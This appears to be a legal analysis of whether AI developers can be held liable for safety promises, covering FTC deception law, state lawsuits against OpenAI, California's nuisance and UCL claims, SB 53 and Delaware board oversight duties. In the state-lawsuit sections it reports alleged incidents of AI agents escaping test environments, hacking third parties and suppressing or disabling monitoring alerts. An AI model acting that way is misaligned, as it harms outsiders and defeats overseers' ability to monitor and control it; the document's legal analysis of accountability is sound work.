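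On the public facts, a deception case over Astra looks weak. It would be much stronger if messages showed that executives had agreed never to rate a model Critical, whatever the tests found, because the promise would then have been false from the start.

The claim that safety is core to the mission would almost certainly not create liability on its own. It has no measurable content, and OpenAI could show that it spends money on safety. An opinion can still be deceptive if the speaker does not believe it, but proving that about a whole company is very difficult. The FTC considers the overall impression a company creates, so the general claim could still help show that OpenAI wanted customers to care about the specific claims printed beside it.

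### What if the company names the reviewers?

Suppose OpenAI added a sentence to that slogan: "Our Safety Advisory Group reviews every frontier model before release." The slogan would still be puffery, but the new sentence would be a statement of fact about current practice. If OpenAI released one model without the review, the sentence would be false, and the FTC could prove it from calendars and meeting minutes without arguing over what counts as safe.

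Naming a body also creates implied claims. Customers would probably assume that the group has qualified members, that it sees the real test results and that its opinion has some influence. If the company kept the sentence on its website after the group had stopped meeting, it would be misleading people on all three points. An appendix saying that the chief executive may decide without the group might not fix the problem, because the FTC does not assume that people read fine print.

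Naming a body would not settle whether Astra was Critical or how much risk is too much, and the sentence could still be true if the reviewers approved a dangerous model. But it would also help an honest company, which could use the group's records to show that it had done what it said.

So a lawyer trying only to reduce liability for deception might well advise a developer to name nobody, but customers would then have less reason to believe the developer.

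### The FTC's present stance

Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* observes that, until recently, the FTC's AI cases mostly concerned companies that exaggerated what their products could do. In August 2026, for example, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 for allegedly deceiving customers about an AI marketing service called "Active Listening". In December 2025, however, the agency set aside its earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, citing the Trump administration's AI policy.

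In July 2026, the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement on AI companies that steer their models' answers towards undisclosed ideological goals. It argued that this could be deceptive because customers expect accuracy and objectivity. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) notes that the FTC quoted the companies' own marketing as evidence of what they had promised. The proposal does not address catastrophic risk, but if the FTC read safety marketing in the same way, some general assurances that companies regard as puffery could count as implied promises.

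*Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) agrees that consumers deserve to know when a system pursues materially different objectives from the ones they expect, but says that other parts of the proposal depart from the FTC's established approach. The International Center for Law & Economics examined what the major providers say about their models and concluded that the FTC might have no viable case under the proposal. That objection has less force against specific safety claims, such as xAI's statement that evaluations are a precondition for release.

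The FTC is now investigating AI safety directly. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic on 30 September, a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House. On 14 October the agency sent each company a civil subpoena of more than 50 pages, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The agency asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, and for marketing materials, which it would need to compare the companies' claims with their conduct. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News, which reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the investigation had begun in the summer.

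On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The agency does not appear to have brought a case against either company yet. An investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing, and nobody outside the agency knows which statements it is examining.

Even if the FTC won, a first case might not cost the company much. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the agency cannot recover money for consumers through its main power to seek injunctions in federal court. The FTC can usually fine a company for deception only after the company has violated an earlier order or a specific rule. A first order would still matter, because the next broken promise could lead to a penalty on the scale of Facebook's.

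### Who else can sue?

Only the FTC can enforce section 5. State attorneys general can sue under state law without showing reliance or financial loss, and several have sued OpenAI.

It is harder for a private customer to sue under California's UCL. Kasky sued Nike without claiming any loss of his own, but since voters changed the law in 2004, a private claimant must have lost money or property. A watchdog such as the Midas Project could not bring Kasky's case today just because it had found that a company made a false statement, and someone who uses a free chatbot would struggle to show a loss. A claimant suing under the UCL's fraudulent branch must also have relied on the statement.

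A paying subscriber could still argue that they would not have bought the product if they had known the truth. The California Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in 2011, in a case about locks falsely labelled "Made in U.S.A.", even though the locks worked. Under the UCL, the subscriber could seek a partial refund and an order to stop the practice, but not damages. Many companies' terms of service also require customers to go to arbitration individually, so a claim over a $20 subscription is not worth the cost.

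A rival developer might have more money at stake. It could sue under the Lanham Act, a federal law that lets companies sue when they lose business because of a competitor's false advertising. The rival would have to show that the safety claim was part of commercial promotion and that customers had switched because of it.

All these claimants face filing deadlines. Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had betrayed its founding promise to remain a nonprofit. In May 2026 an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had misled him, as Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) points out.

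Musk's claims were subject to a three-year limit, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), while the UCL allows four years. If a court counted from the announcement of the 20% pledge, the deadline to sue would fall in July 2027, when OpenAI's four-year period for keeping the pledge also ends. A court might count from a later date, when the customer paid or when OpenAI broke the promise, but a customer who waited to see whether OpenAI would keep it would risk missing the deadline.

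## What do the state lawsuits against OpenAI make of its safety promises?

At least ten US states sued OpenAI between June and November 2026, all under consumer protection laws. Florida sued first, mainly over whether ChatGPT is safe for its users. California sued last, over whether OpenAI was developing and testing its models as carefully as it had told the public, so its case comes closest to a lawsuit about a broken safety framework. No court has yet ruled on whether any of OpenAI's statements were false, and the states' claims about its conduct are still allegations, except where OpenAI has admitted them.

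### Florida and the safety of ChatGPT

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, sued five OpenAI entities on 1 June in a state court in Highlands County, and he also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. His complaint has ten counts, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. Four come under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which resembles California's Unfair Competition Law. The rest cover negligence, defective products, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

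In his *Complaint* (2026), Florida Attorney General Uthmeier begins his account of OpenAI's marketing with the company's statement that safety "is thus core to our mission". That statement alone is probably puffery, but Uthmeier also cites more specific messages. He says OpenAI assured parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers and encouraged people to trust it with their healthcare. The company also advertised the chatbot as able to help run a 2,000-acre farm, without mentioning that it makes mistakes.

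Uthmeier alleges that the free version of ChatGPT does not check users' ages, and that parents get alerts only if they have linked their account to their child's. He cites researchers who posed as teenagers and reported that ChatGPT gave them a cursory warning, then detailed plans for drug use, restrictive diets or self-injury. He also cites several deaths, including that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with the chatbot. Much of this comes from press reports and private lawsuits, so Florida still has to prove it.

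The claim about teenagers is probably the strongest part of the deception case. Parents care whether a product might harm their child, so materiality is easy to show, and a court can compare the assurance with what ChatGPT tells a 13-year-old. OpenAI could argue that no sensible parent takes "safe" to mean that nothing will ever go wrong. Firestone made a similar argument about "The Safe Tire" and lost, though "safe" might reasonably mean less for a chatbot than for a tyre.

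Florida can collect up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, four times the maximum under the UCL. *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*, an explainer on the case, notes that "wilful" covers a company that should have known its conduct was deceptive. The state therefore doesn't have to prove that OpenAI knew. It is also seeking damages and the profits from the alleged wrongdoing, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

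### How model testing entered the cases

Florida filed its complaint before the Hugging Face attack. On 3 August, after news of the attack broke, fifteen attorneys general, including Uthmeier, wrote to Altman that OpenAI might have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy statutes (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Relying on public reporting, they objected that OpenAI had tested a dangerous model "without reasonable controls or oversight". They did not identify a promise that OpenAI had broken.

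The letter has some legal force as a warning, though it is not a court order. The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and said that a court might penalise it for failing to do so if they later sued. They listed eleven kinds of material, including OpenAI's rules for running evaluations safely, records of earlier intrusions, and any concerns or recommendations about extra safeguards. That last category could be especially useful against a company where it is unclear who made decisions, because it should show who asked for a safeguard and who turned them down.

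The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop all internal evaluations that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it showed it could control them. The request is understandable after an escape, but it conflicts with OpenAI's safety framework, which relies on such evaluations to measure how dangerous a model is. A company that stopped them would have to hold back its next model or release it without knowing how dangerous it was. OpenAI kept testing Astra that month under tighter controls.

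On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the Florida court for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that Uthmeier wants the court to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. The motion is part of the June case but relies on newer events. Sutton (2026) describes these in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* as incidents in which OpenAI's systems broke free of their constraints, hacked third parties' servers and infiltrated government websites, sometimes without the company's knowledge.

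*Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports Uthmeier's argument that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology. If the court agreed, OpenAI would no longer be the only judge of whether its safeguards were good enough, which would be a much bigger change than a fine. But the motion is ambitious, and OpenAI could object that the June complaint is about a consumer product and gives the court little basis for controlling research, and that a Florida court should not supervise work done in California. The part about minors fits the original case much better. The court does not appear to have granted either request.

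Eight more states sued on 14 October, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Six of them had signed the August letter. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, and that 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

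The states suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT harms children and gives dangerous advice, and that the company created agents that hacked other companies. They also allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). "Adequate" is a vague word, so to prove that the testing was inadequate, the states will need a standard, perhaps from expert witnesses or OpenAI's own staff.

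OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading" protections for young people and wanted states to make policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, so all the allegations about children may concern an older product. The states doubt that the new version is any safer, and the watchdog Common Sense Media found that some of its protections did not work as intended. New protections would not excuse earlier false statements, but they could affect what a court orders OpenAI to do.

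The October cases may well end in settlements. Fortune reports that Meta agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over young people's use of Facebook and Instagram, and promised stronger safety measures. A settlement like that could change how OpenAI tests models without any court deciding what its promises meant.

### California's complaint

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November. The Foundation is the nonprofit at the top of OpenAI's structure, and the Group is the for-profit company beneath it. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings claims under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and its public nuisance law.

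Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly gave users and the public misleading assurances that it had appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products, including robust monitoring of its models and secure test environments that would stop a model from breaking out and causing damage. He says OpenAI deliberately removed protections during testing, then missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. He also says that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

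He says that, besides the July attack, OpenAI's agents have attacked databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases containing health information. He also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself. A month earlier, OpenAI had told the eight states that its review had found nothing close to the July incident. Both accounts could be true if the other attacks were much smaller, but OpenAI will probably have to explain what it meant.

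In the complaint, Bonta says OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is his description of an admission, not a court's finding, and he does not give alongside it the details needed to judge its importance. A "loss of control" might mean anything from an agent briefly reaching a website it should not have visited to an attack on another company. The number of tests matters too, since 80 failures in a thousand would be much worse than 80 in ten million.

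The most important question may be when OpenAI learned of the escapes. If it knew about dozens of them while it described its test environments as secure, Bonta has a strong case that it misled people. If it found most of them afterwards by searching old records, the number of escapes is better evidence of poor monitoring than of deception.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, highlights his claim that the company withheld details of "the full universe of incidents". If his account is accurate, Bonta sued without seeing much of OpenAI's internal correspondence. He makes his factual allegations "on information and belief", a standard phrase for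 claims that a party believes but may not know first-hand. The lawsuit gives him stronger means of getting documents and the power to question employees under oath.

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office. The case is at an early stage, and a defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond in court after receiving a complaint.

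### Can a promise about testing deceive a customer?

Florida is relying on statements like "ChatGPT is safe for teenagers," which describes a product and is addressed to the people who might suffer if it is false. California is relying on statements like "We test our models in secure environments," which describes work that customers never see, and the damage falls on outsiders such as Hugging Face. California will therefore find it harder to show that the statement mattered to customers. It could argue that businesses choosing a supplier care whether the supplier's experiments might lead to attacks on their own systems, which seems plausible, at least for large customers.

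Falsity may be easier to prove in California, because whether a test environment contained the agents is a yes-or-no question, while whether a chatbot is safe is open to argument. OpenAI has acknowledged that it was not monitoring the escaped model. If Bonta can produce a statement that OpenAI monitored all such tests, the vagueness of a word like "robust" won't help the company much, since it did not monitor this model at all. OpenAI has a better defence if it said only that it used monitoring in general.

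Pusateri's point about other labs does little to answer the deception claim, because a company that faces the same difficulty as its rivals can still mislead people about how well it is coping. His description of the industry does have some support, though. Johnson reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on instructions in prompts. That might help OpenAI argue that its precautions were reasonable by the standards of the time, but it could equally suggest that the whole industry's precautions were poor.

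OpenAI has also published some of the evidence against itself. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta also cites a research report OpenAI published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These disclosures would make it difficult for OpenAI to keep giving its earlier assurances without qualification, but neither shows that the assurances were false when OpenAI made them.

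### Why did California not lead with SB 53?

The complaint's title page cites only the UCL and the nuisance statute, and Bonta does not mention SB 53 in the introduction, although the charge that OpenAI did not follow its own policies sounds like a violation of that law. He could still rely on SB 53 through the UCL's unlawful prong.

Bonta probably chose the older laws because they offer him more and require him to prove less. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines. To show that OpenAI broke its safety framework, he would also have to establish that the framework applied to an unreleased research model, and how.

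The UCL and SB 53 also treat misleading statements differently. Under the UCL, Bonta can challenge a statement about ordinary test security even if it is unrelated to catastrophic risk or the framework, and OpenAI cannot rely on SB 53's good-faith exception.

The UCL's penalties could be smaller or much larger than SB 53's, depending on what the court counts as a violation. At the UCL's maximum of $2,500 per violation, counting only 80 losses of control would bring $200,000, less than SB 53's $1 million maximum for a single violation. Counting 100,000 misleading communications to customers would bring $250 million. Bonta therefore has a financial reason to focus on OpenAI's statements as well as its agents' actions.

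Bonta's introduction does not make clear which internal policies he means. If he means the Preparedness Framework, its loose wording will make his case harder. But companies often give staff more detailed instructions, such as who must approve a test or what must be checked before it starts. Breaking an unpublished rule does not in itself deceive the public, but it could be good evidence that OpenAI was not exercising the strict control it had described. Its staff would also find it harder to explain away a breach of a precise instruction than a breach of a published promise to reduce risk "sufficiently".

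Relying on the UCL also means that Bonta could win without the court deciding SB 53's main question, which is what it means for a developer to "comply with" a vague framework.

### Public nuisance does not require a promise

A public nuisance is an activity or condition, such as a factory polluting a river, that unreasonably interferes with a right shared by the public. Under California law, it has to affect a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. The court asks whether the interference is serious and whether the harm outweighs the usefulness of the defendant's conduct. The state can then ask for abatement, which means the defendant has to stop the activity, make it safe or pay to fix the problem.

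A factory's pollution of a river can be a nuisance whether its owner promised to keep the water clean, said nothing, or openly warned that it was unsafe. A developer therefore cannot protect itself from a nuisance claim by having a vague safety framework or none at all. Its public statements can still matter as evidence of what it knew. Bonta points out that OpenAI has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which makes it harder for the company to say that it could not have foreseen one.

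States have had mixed results using nuisance law against modern businesses. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld a ruling against ConAgra and two other companies over lead paint, because they or their predecessors had promoted it for use in homes knowing it was dangerous. The companies settled for $305 million two years later. But in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that nuisance law did not cover making, marketing and selling a lawful product.

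Florida's nuisance claim is vulnerable to that objection because it concerns a product that people choose to use. California's claim is more like a traditional nuisance case, since the danger came from OpenAI's own operations and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. Bonta argues similarly that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from "AI companies' unsafe experiments".

OpenAI could still reasonably argue that the known victims are particular organisations, not a considerable number of people. Bonta answers that a future loss of control could threaten anything that relies on a computer system or an internet connection. That may be true, but courts are usually more cautious about harm that might happen than about harm that already has. OpenAI could add that testing models for hacking ability is useful safety work, and that it has since fixed the worst problems. Bonta will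 probably reply that similar incidents have come to light since July.

If California wins an abatement order, the judge will have to decide what safe testing involves. The order might specify how OpenAI isolates its test environments, or when a person must monitor the tests. OpenAI would then have to meet at least some criteria that it did not write and could not revise by itself.

### A promise made to the state

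OpenAI made one set of safety promises in a binding agreement, so it cannot simply rewrite them. It began as a nonprofit, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in the state, so OpenAI needed his cooperation when it restructured its for-profit business in October 2025. It signed the agreement in return for his not opposing the plan. The agreement's security commitments include an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report.

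The Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the Foundation's board and is separate from the internal Safety Advisory Group. Under the terms OpenAI accepted from California and Delaware, where it is incorporated, the committee can demand extra safeguards or halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the for-profit company's.

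The agreement makes it much clearer who can stop a release, but does not settle when the committee must stop one. If the committee approved a dangerous model after a proper review, it probably would not breach the agreement.

A promise in an agreement with the state still binds OpenAI more firmly than the same promise on a website. If OpenAI abandoned a committee it had only advertised, a claimant would have to show that the change misled people about something that mattered to them. Under the agreement, Bonta would mainly have to show that OpenAI had promised the review and not carried it out. OpenAI also can't change the terms just by publishing a new blog post. But enforcement depends on the attorney general, and a customer or a watchdog such as the Midas Project generally could not sue over a breach.

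The title page of Bonta's November complaint does not list breach of this agreement among its claims, possibly because the committee's power to halt a model matters most at release and the July attack happened during testing. But if "each model" includes research models, Bonta could ask whether the committee ever reviewed the one behind most of the attack. The answer should be in the committee's minutes, which the Foundation may have to hand over as a party to the case.

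## Can directors be liable for failing to oversee safety commitments?

Directors who neglect their company's safety commitments can be personally liable to the company, but only if they acted in bad faith and not just carelessly. A claimant has to show that the board made no real attempt to learn what was happening, or that it knew of wrongdoing and let it continue.

Most of the law on this oversight duty comes from Delaware. American courts generally judge directors by the law of the state where the company is incorporated, even if a shareholder sues in another state. At the start of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, were all incorporated in Delaware.

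### What the duty requires

The duty is named after Caremark, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million to resolve allegations that it had rewarded doctors for referring patients. Shareholders brought a derivative suit, saying the directors should have prevented this. Chancellor William Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's company disputes, thought the claim was weak, and in 1996 he approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing. He called the shareholders' theory "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win with, but he also wrote that a board must try in good faith to make sure that important information reaches it.

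Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court turned Allen's reasoning into a firm test. Directors are liable if they completely failed to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. In either case, they must have known that they were not doing their duty. Shareholders had sued fifteen current and former directors of AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in fines and penalties over alleged violations of a federal law against money laundering (Richards, Layton & Finger, *The AmSouth Litigation*, 2020). The directors had approved compliance policies, made staff responsible for them and received regular reports, so the court dismissed the suit despite the fines.

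Bad faith matters because most large companies have an exculpation clause in their charters. Delaware allows these clauses, which free directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness. But they cannot protect a disloyal director, and Delaware treats a bad-faith failure of oversight as disloyalty, as The D&O Diary's *AI Governance is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) explains. An oversight claim is therefore one of the few ways to make directors pay damages for a company's disaster.

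### Blue Bell, Boeing and McDonald's

These claims almost always failed until 2019, when the Delaware Supreme Court revived one involving the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Chief Justice Leo Strine (2019) recounts that the company's managers received ten positive tests for listeria, a dangerous bacterium, during 2014. In 2015 an outbreak killed three people, and the company recalled all its products and laid off over a third of its workforce. A shareholder obtained the board's minutes and found no discussion of listeria before the recall. He alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it.

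The directors replied that Blue Bell had safety manuals, outside audits and frequent government inspections. The Delaware Supreme Court said these showed only that managers were following routine rules. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold little except ice cream, so the board itself had to try to monitor it. The parties settled for $60 million in 2020.

An AI developer could have the same problem if it has a published framework, a team of evaluators and a safety report for every model, but its board never asks about any of them. No court has decided whether catastrophic risk is mission critical for a developer, but it seems a strong candidate when the company warns that its main product could contribute to thousands of deaths.

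In 2021 the Court of Chancery let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors, after two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people (*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*). The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the directors had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The court found it plausible that the board had failed in both ways, by having no safety reporting system of its own and by ignoring the very serious warning of the first crash. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

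In January 2023, the court held in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* that officers, like directors, have an oversight duty, though theirs is generally limited to the part of the business they run. Shareholders had accused David Fairhurst, the company's global head of human resources, of consciously ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment, according to Millard, Frank and colleagues in *Court of Chancery Declines to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Derivative Claims*. On the court's reasoning, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer probably has an oversight duty for the company's safety policy, and a chief executive has one for the whole company.

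But Fairhurst never had to pay, because the court dismissed the whole case on 1 March, as Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reports. The directors had responded to the harassment once they knew about it, so the claim against them failed. That also ended the claim against Fairhurst, because the right to sue an officer belongs to the company and the board normally decides whether to use it. A shareholder can sue without the board's approval only by showing that at least half the directors cannot judge the matter impartially, perhaps because they would probably be liable themselves or are close to the person accused. Duane Morris' *Demand Futility Saves McDonald's Former Executive* (2023) explains that McDonald's directors faced no serious risk of liability, so the decision whether to sue Fairhurst was theirs.

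A second Boeing case shows how much a working oversight system protects a board. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet because workers had removed its bolts during a repair and never put them back. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) notes that Boeing had by then introduced new quality programmes and expanded its reporting to the board. Shareholders argued that the directors had ignored warnings and kept production targets they knew were risky.

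The court dismissed the suit in August 2026. The shareholders had not shown that the production targets broke any law, and the board's knowledge of general safety risks did not prove bad faith, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026). Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* describes the ruling as less friendly to shareholders than other recent ones. A model release schedule is similar to a production target. Directors who kept to an ambitious schedule, knowing that frontier models are dangerous in general, would probably avoid liability under this ruling as long as they received regular safety reports and responded to them.

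### Why ignoring a voluntary policy is usually not enough

Delaware judges distinguish between a company that breaks the law and one that takes a business risk that turns out badly. Directors cannot authorize lawbreaking, but weighing business risks is most of their job, and judges are reluctant to second-guess them after a disaster. Following a voluntary safety framework is a matter of business risk. If no law required the company to follow it, directors who let it lapse were arguably just accepting more risk.

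The closest precedent is the derivative suit over the hacking of SolarWinds, whose software helps companies and government agencies manage their computer networks. Russian hackers hid malicious code in the software's updates, which may have reached up to 18,000 customers. The company's shares lost almost 40% of their value after it disclosed the attack in December 2020.

The shareholders alleged that the full board did not discuss cybersecurity once in the 26 months between the company's stock market listing and the attack. They said a committee had heard one briefing on it, in February 2019, and that a follow-up planned for the next year never took place. They also said the company used the password "solarwinds123" until at least November 2019.

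Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock of the Delaware Court of Chancery nevertheless dismissed the case in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund, et al. v. Mike Bingle, et al* (2022). The shareholders had cited guidance from the federal securities regulator and the New York Stock Exchange, but neither document set binding rules for managing cybersecurity. The board had also given responsibility for cybersecurity to two genuine committees. The committees had kept the other directors poorly informed, but Glasscock said a "subpar reporting system" was not the same as having none. Nobody had told the board about the password, so it could not have ignored that warning in bad faith. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal for the same reasons in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2023), an order signed by Justice Valihura.

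Glasscock left open whether directors could ever be liable for ignoring a pure business risk. He could imagine an extreme case, but no Delaware court had found directors liable on that basis. A developer's own pre-2026 framework was, if anything, weaker than the stock exchange's guide, because the developer could rewrite it at any time.

He also doubted that the SolarWinds board's inaction was closely enough connected to a crime that outsiders committed against the company. This part of his reasoning would help OpenAI's directors less, because in the Hugging Face attack OpenAI's own agents did the hacking, during a test that OpenAI had designed and was not properly monitoring. That ties the company's conduct much more closely to the harm, but a shareholder would still have to prove that the directors acted in bad faith.

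### Does SB 53 make the framework a legal duty?

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to comply with their own frameworks. This gives shareholders an answer to the SolarWinds ruling, because directors who knowingly allow a violation are letting the company break the law, which no board may treat as a business risk. The same would apply under New York's law from 2027 and Illinois's framework duties from 2028.

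Meta's directors have already faced a similar case. After Facebook paid $5 billion for allegedly violating its FTC order on privacy, shareholders sued its directors and officers, alleging that they had knowingly allowed the violations. The $8 billion claim went to trial on 16 July 2025, and the defendants settled during the trial for $190 million. It was perhaps the first oversight claim involving a director of a public company to reach trial, according to Yehonatan Shiman in a September 2026 post on Columbia Law School's corporate law blog.

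The argument from SB 53 seems sound as a matter of principle, but the FTC's order was more demanding than most safety frameworks and came with outside audits. How well the argument works will depend on what the directors knew. Take again the developer that skips a bioweapons test its framework had promised:

- The safety team tells a board committee that the company has skipped the test, and the directors approve the release anyway. This is probably bad faith, because they knew of a plain violation.
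- The company's lawyers tell the committee that the wording does not require a test for this model. The directors can say that they relied on advice and believed the release was legal, even if the lawyers were wrong.
- Managers tell the board nothing. The directors are liable only if they had made no real effort to set up a way of hearing about such things.

Loose wording makes the second situation much more common. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI said its internal experts agreed that the extra safeguards were not mandatory. If the directors had received the same assurance, a shareholder would find it very hard to prove they knew otherwise, even if a court later accepted the Midas Project's reading. Knowledge of a breach would be even harder to prove for a promise to keep risks "acceptable", because a director could hardly know the company had broken it unless somebody inside had said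 the risks were unacceptable.

SB 53's low penalties matter less to directors' liability than to the company's. Delaware judges treat a decision to break the law for profit as disloyal even if the company comes out ahead, so a director can't justify a violation by arguing that releasing a model on time was worth a $1 million fine. But the size of the fine does affect how much a shareholder's derivative suit can recover, because recovery is based on what the company lost. Larger losses would have to come from lawsuits, cancelled contracts or an order to stop selling the model.

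The statute's quarterly whistleblowing reports also make it harder for a board to stay uninformed, because an engineer's complaint about a missing safeguard should normally reach the directors within about three months. Directors who received such a complaint and did nothing would be in a far worse position than SolarWinds' directors, who did not know about the password.

Lawyers have made parts of this argument, though not all were writing about SB 53. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* notes that in fields such as financial auditing, the law sets a minimum that lets directors feel fairly sure they have not failed completely in their oversight. AI regulation, it says, is more fragmented. It also advises boards to consider AI risk across the whole enterprise. SB 53 could provide the missing minimum for large developers. That would help directors as well as claimants, because a board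 that received and discussed the required reports would have good evidence of a working oversight system.

*Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Matera, 2026) discusses companies that use AI for oversight, such as monitoring compliance or detecting security threats. Many AI developers use AI this way when they test their models. *Algorithmic Oversight* (Matera, 2026) stresses that the Delaware doctrine has always centered on information. OpenAI's disclosure that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts is therefore relevant to its board. Directors who know that a monitor can fail in this way should probably ask for a second source of information, though failing to ask would normally be carelessness, not bad faith.

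### What if nobody was in charge?

A board may have a reporting system even if the company's framework names no decision-maker. xAI's directors might have received weekly safety briefings that the company didn't mention in any public document. A shareholder would have to ask for the company's records to find out.

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute lets shareholders inspect records for a proper purpose, which includes investigating suspected wrongdoing. The Blue Bell shareholder got the board minutes this way. Courts sometimes ordered companies to hand over emails too, especially if the directors had done business informally.

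Delaware narrowed this right in March 2025. A shareholder can now generally obtain only the formal documents on a statutory list. These are mainly the charter and bylaws, recent financial statements and shareholder communications, minutes of board and committee meetings, materials directors received for their decisions, and questionnaires about directors' independence. The shareholder must describe the purpose of the request and the records sought "with reasonable particularity". If the company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent. To get anything else, the shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential.

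The change does little to weaken a claim that no reporting system existed, because most of the evidence for that is in the minutes. The Blue Bell case succeeded at the first stage because the minutes did not mention listeria. The change does much more to weaken a claim that directors ignored warnings. Safety staff are likely to raise concerns by email or chat, and a shareholder now has little chance of seeing those messages before suing. Without them, it is hard to describe the directors' bad faith in the detail Delaware requires, and a court will dismiss a complaint that lacks this detail before the shareholder can demand more documents.

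If a chief executive approves each release in a chat thread and the board never votes on it, the board's minutes will not mention the release. A shareholder who sues can argue, as in Blue Bell, that this shows the board had no system for overseeing safety. But the company may defeat that argument with the minutes of a few committee meetings, since SolarWinds' directors avoided liability even though a board committee was briefed on cybersecurity only once in 26 months. The shareholder also cannot show that the directors consciously ignored a warning if none ever reached them.

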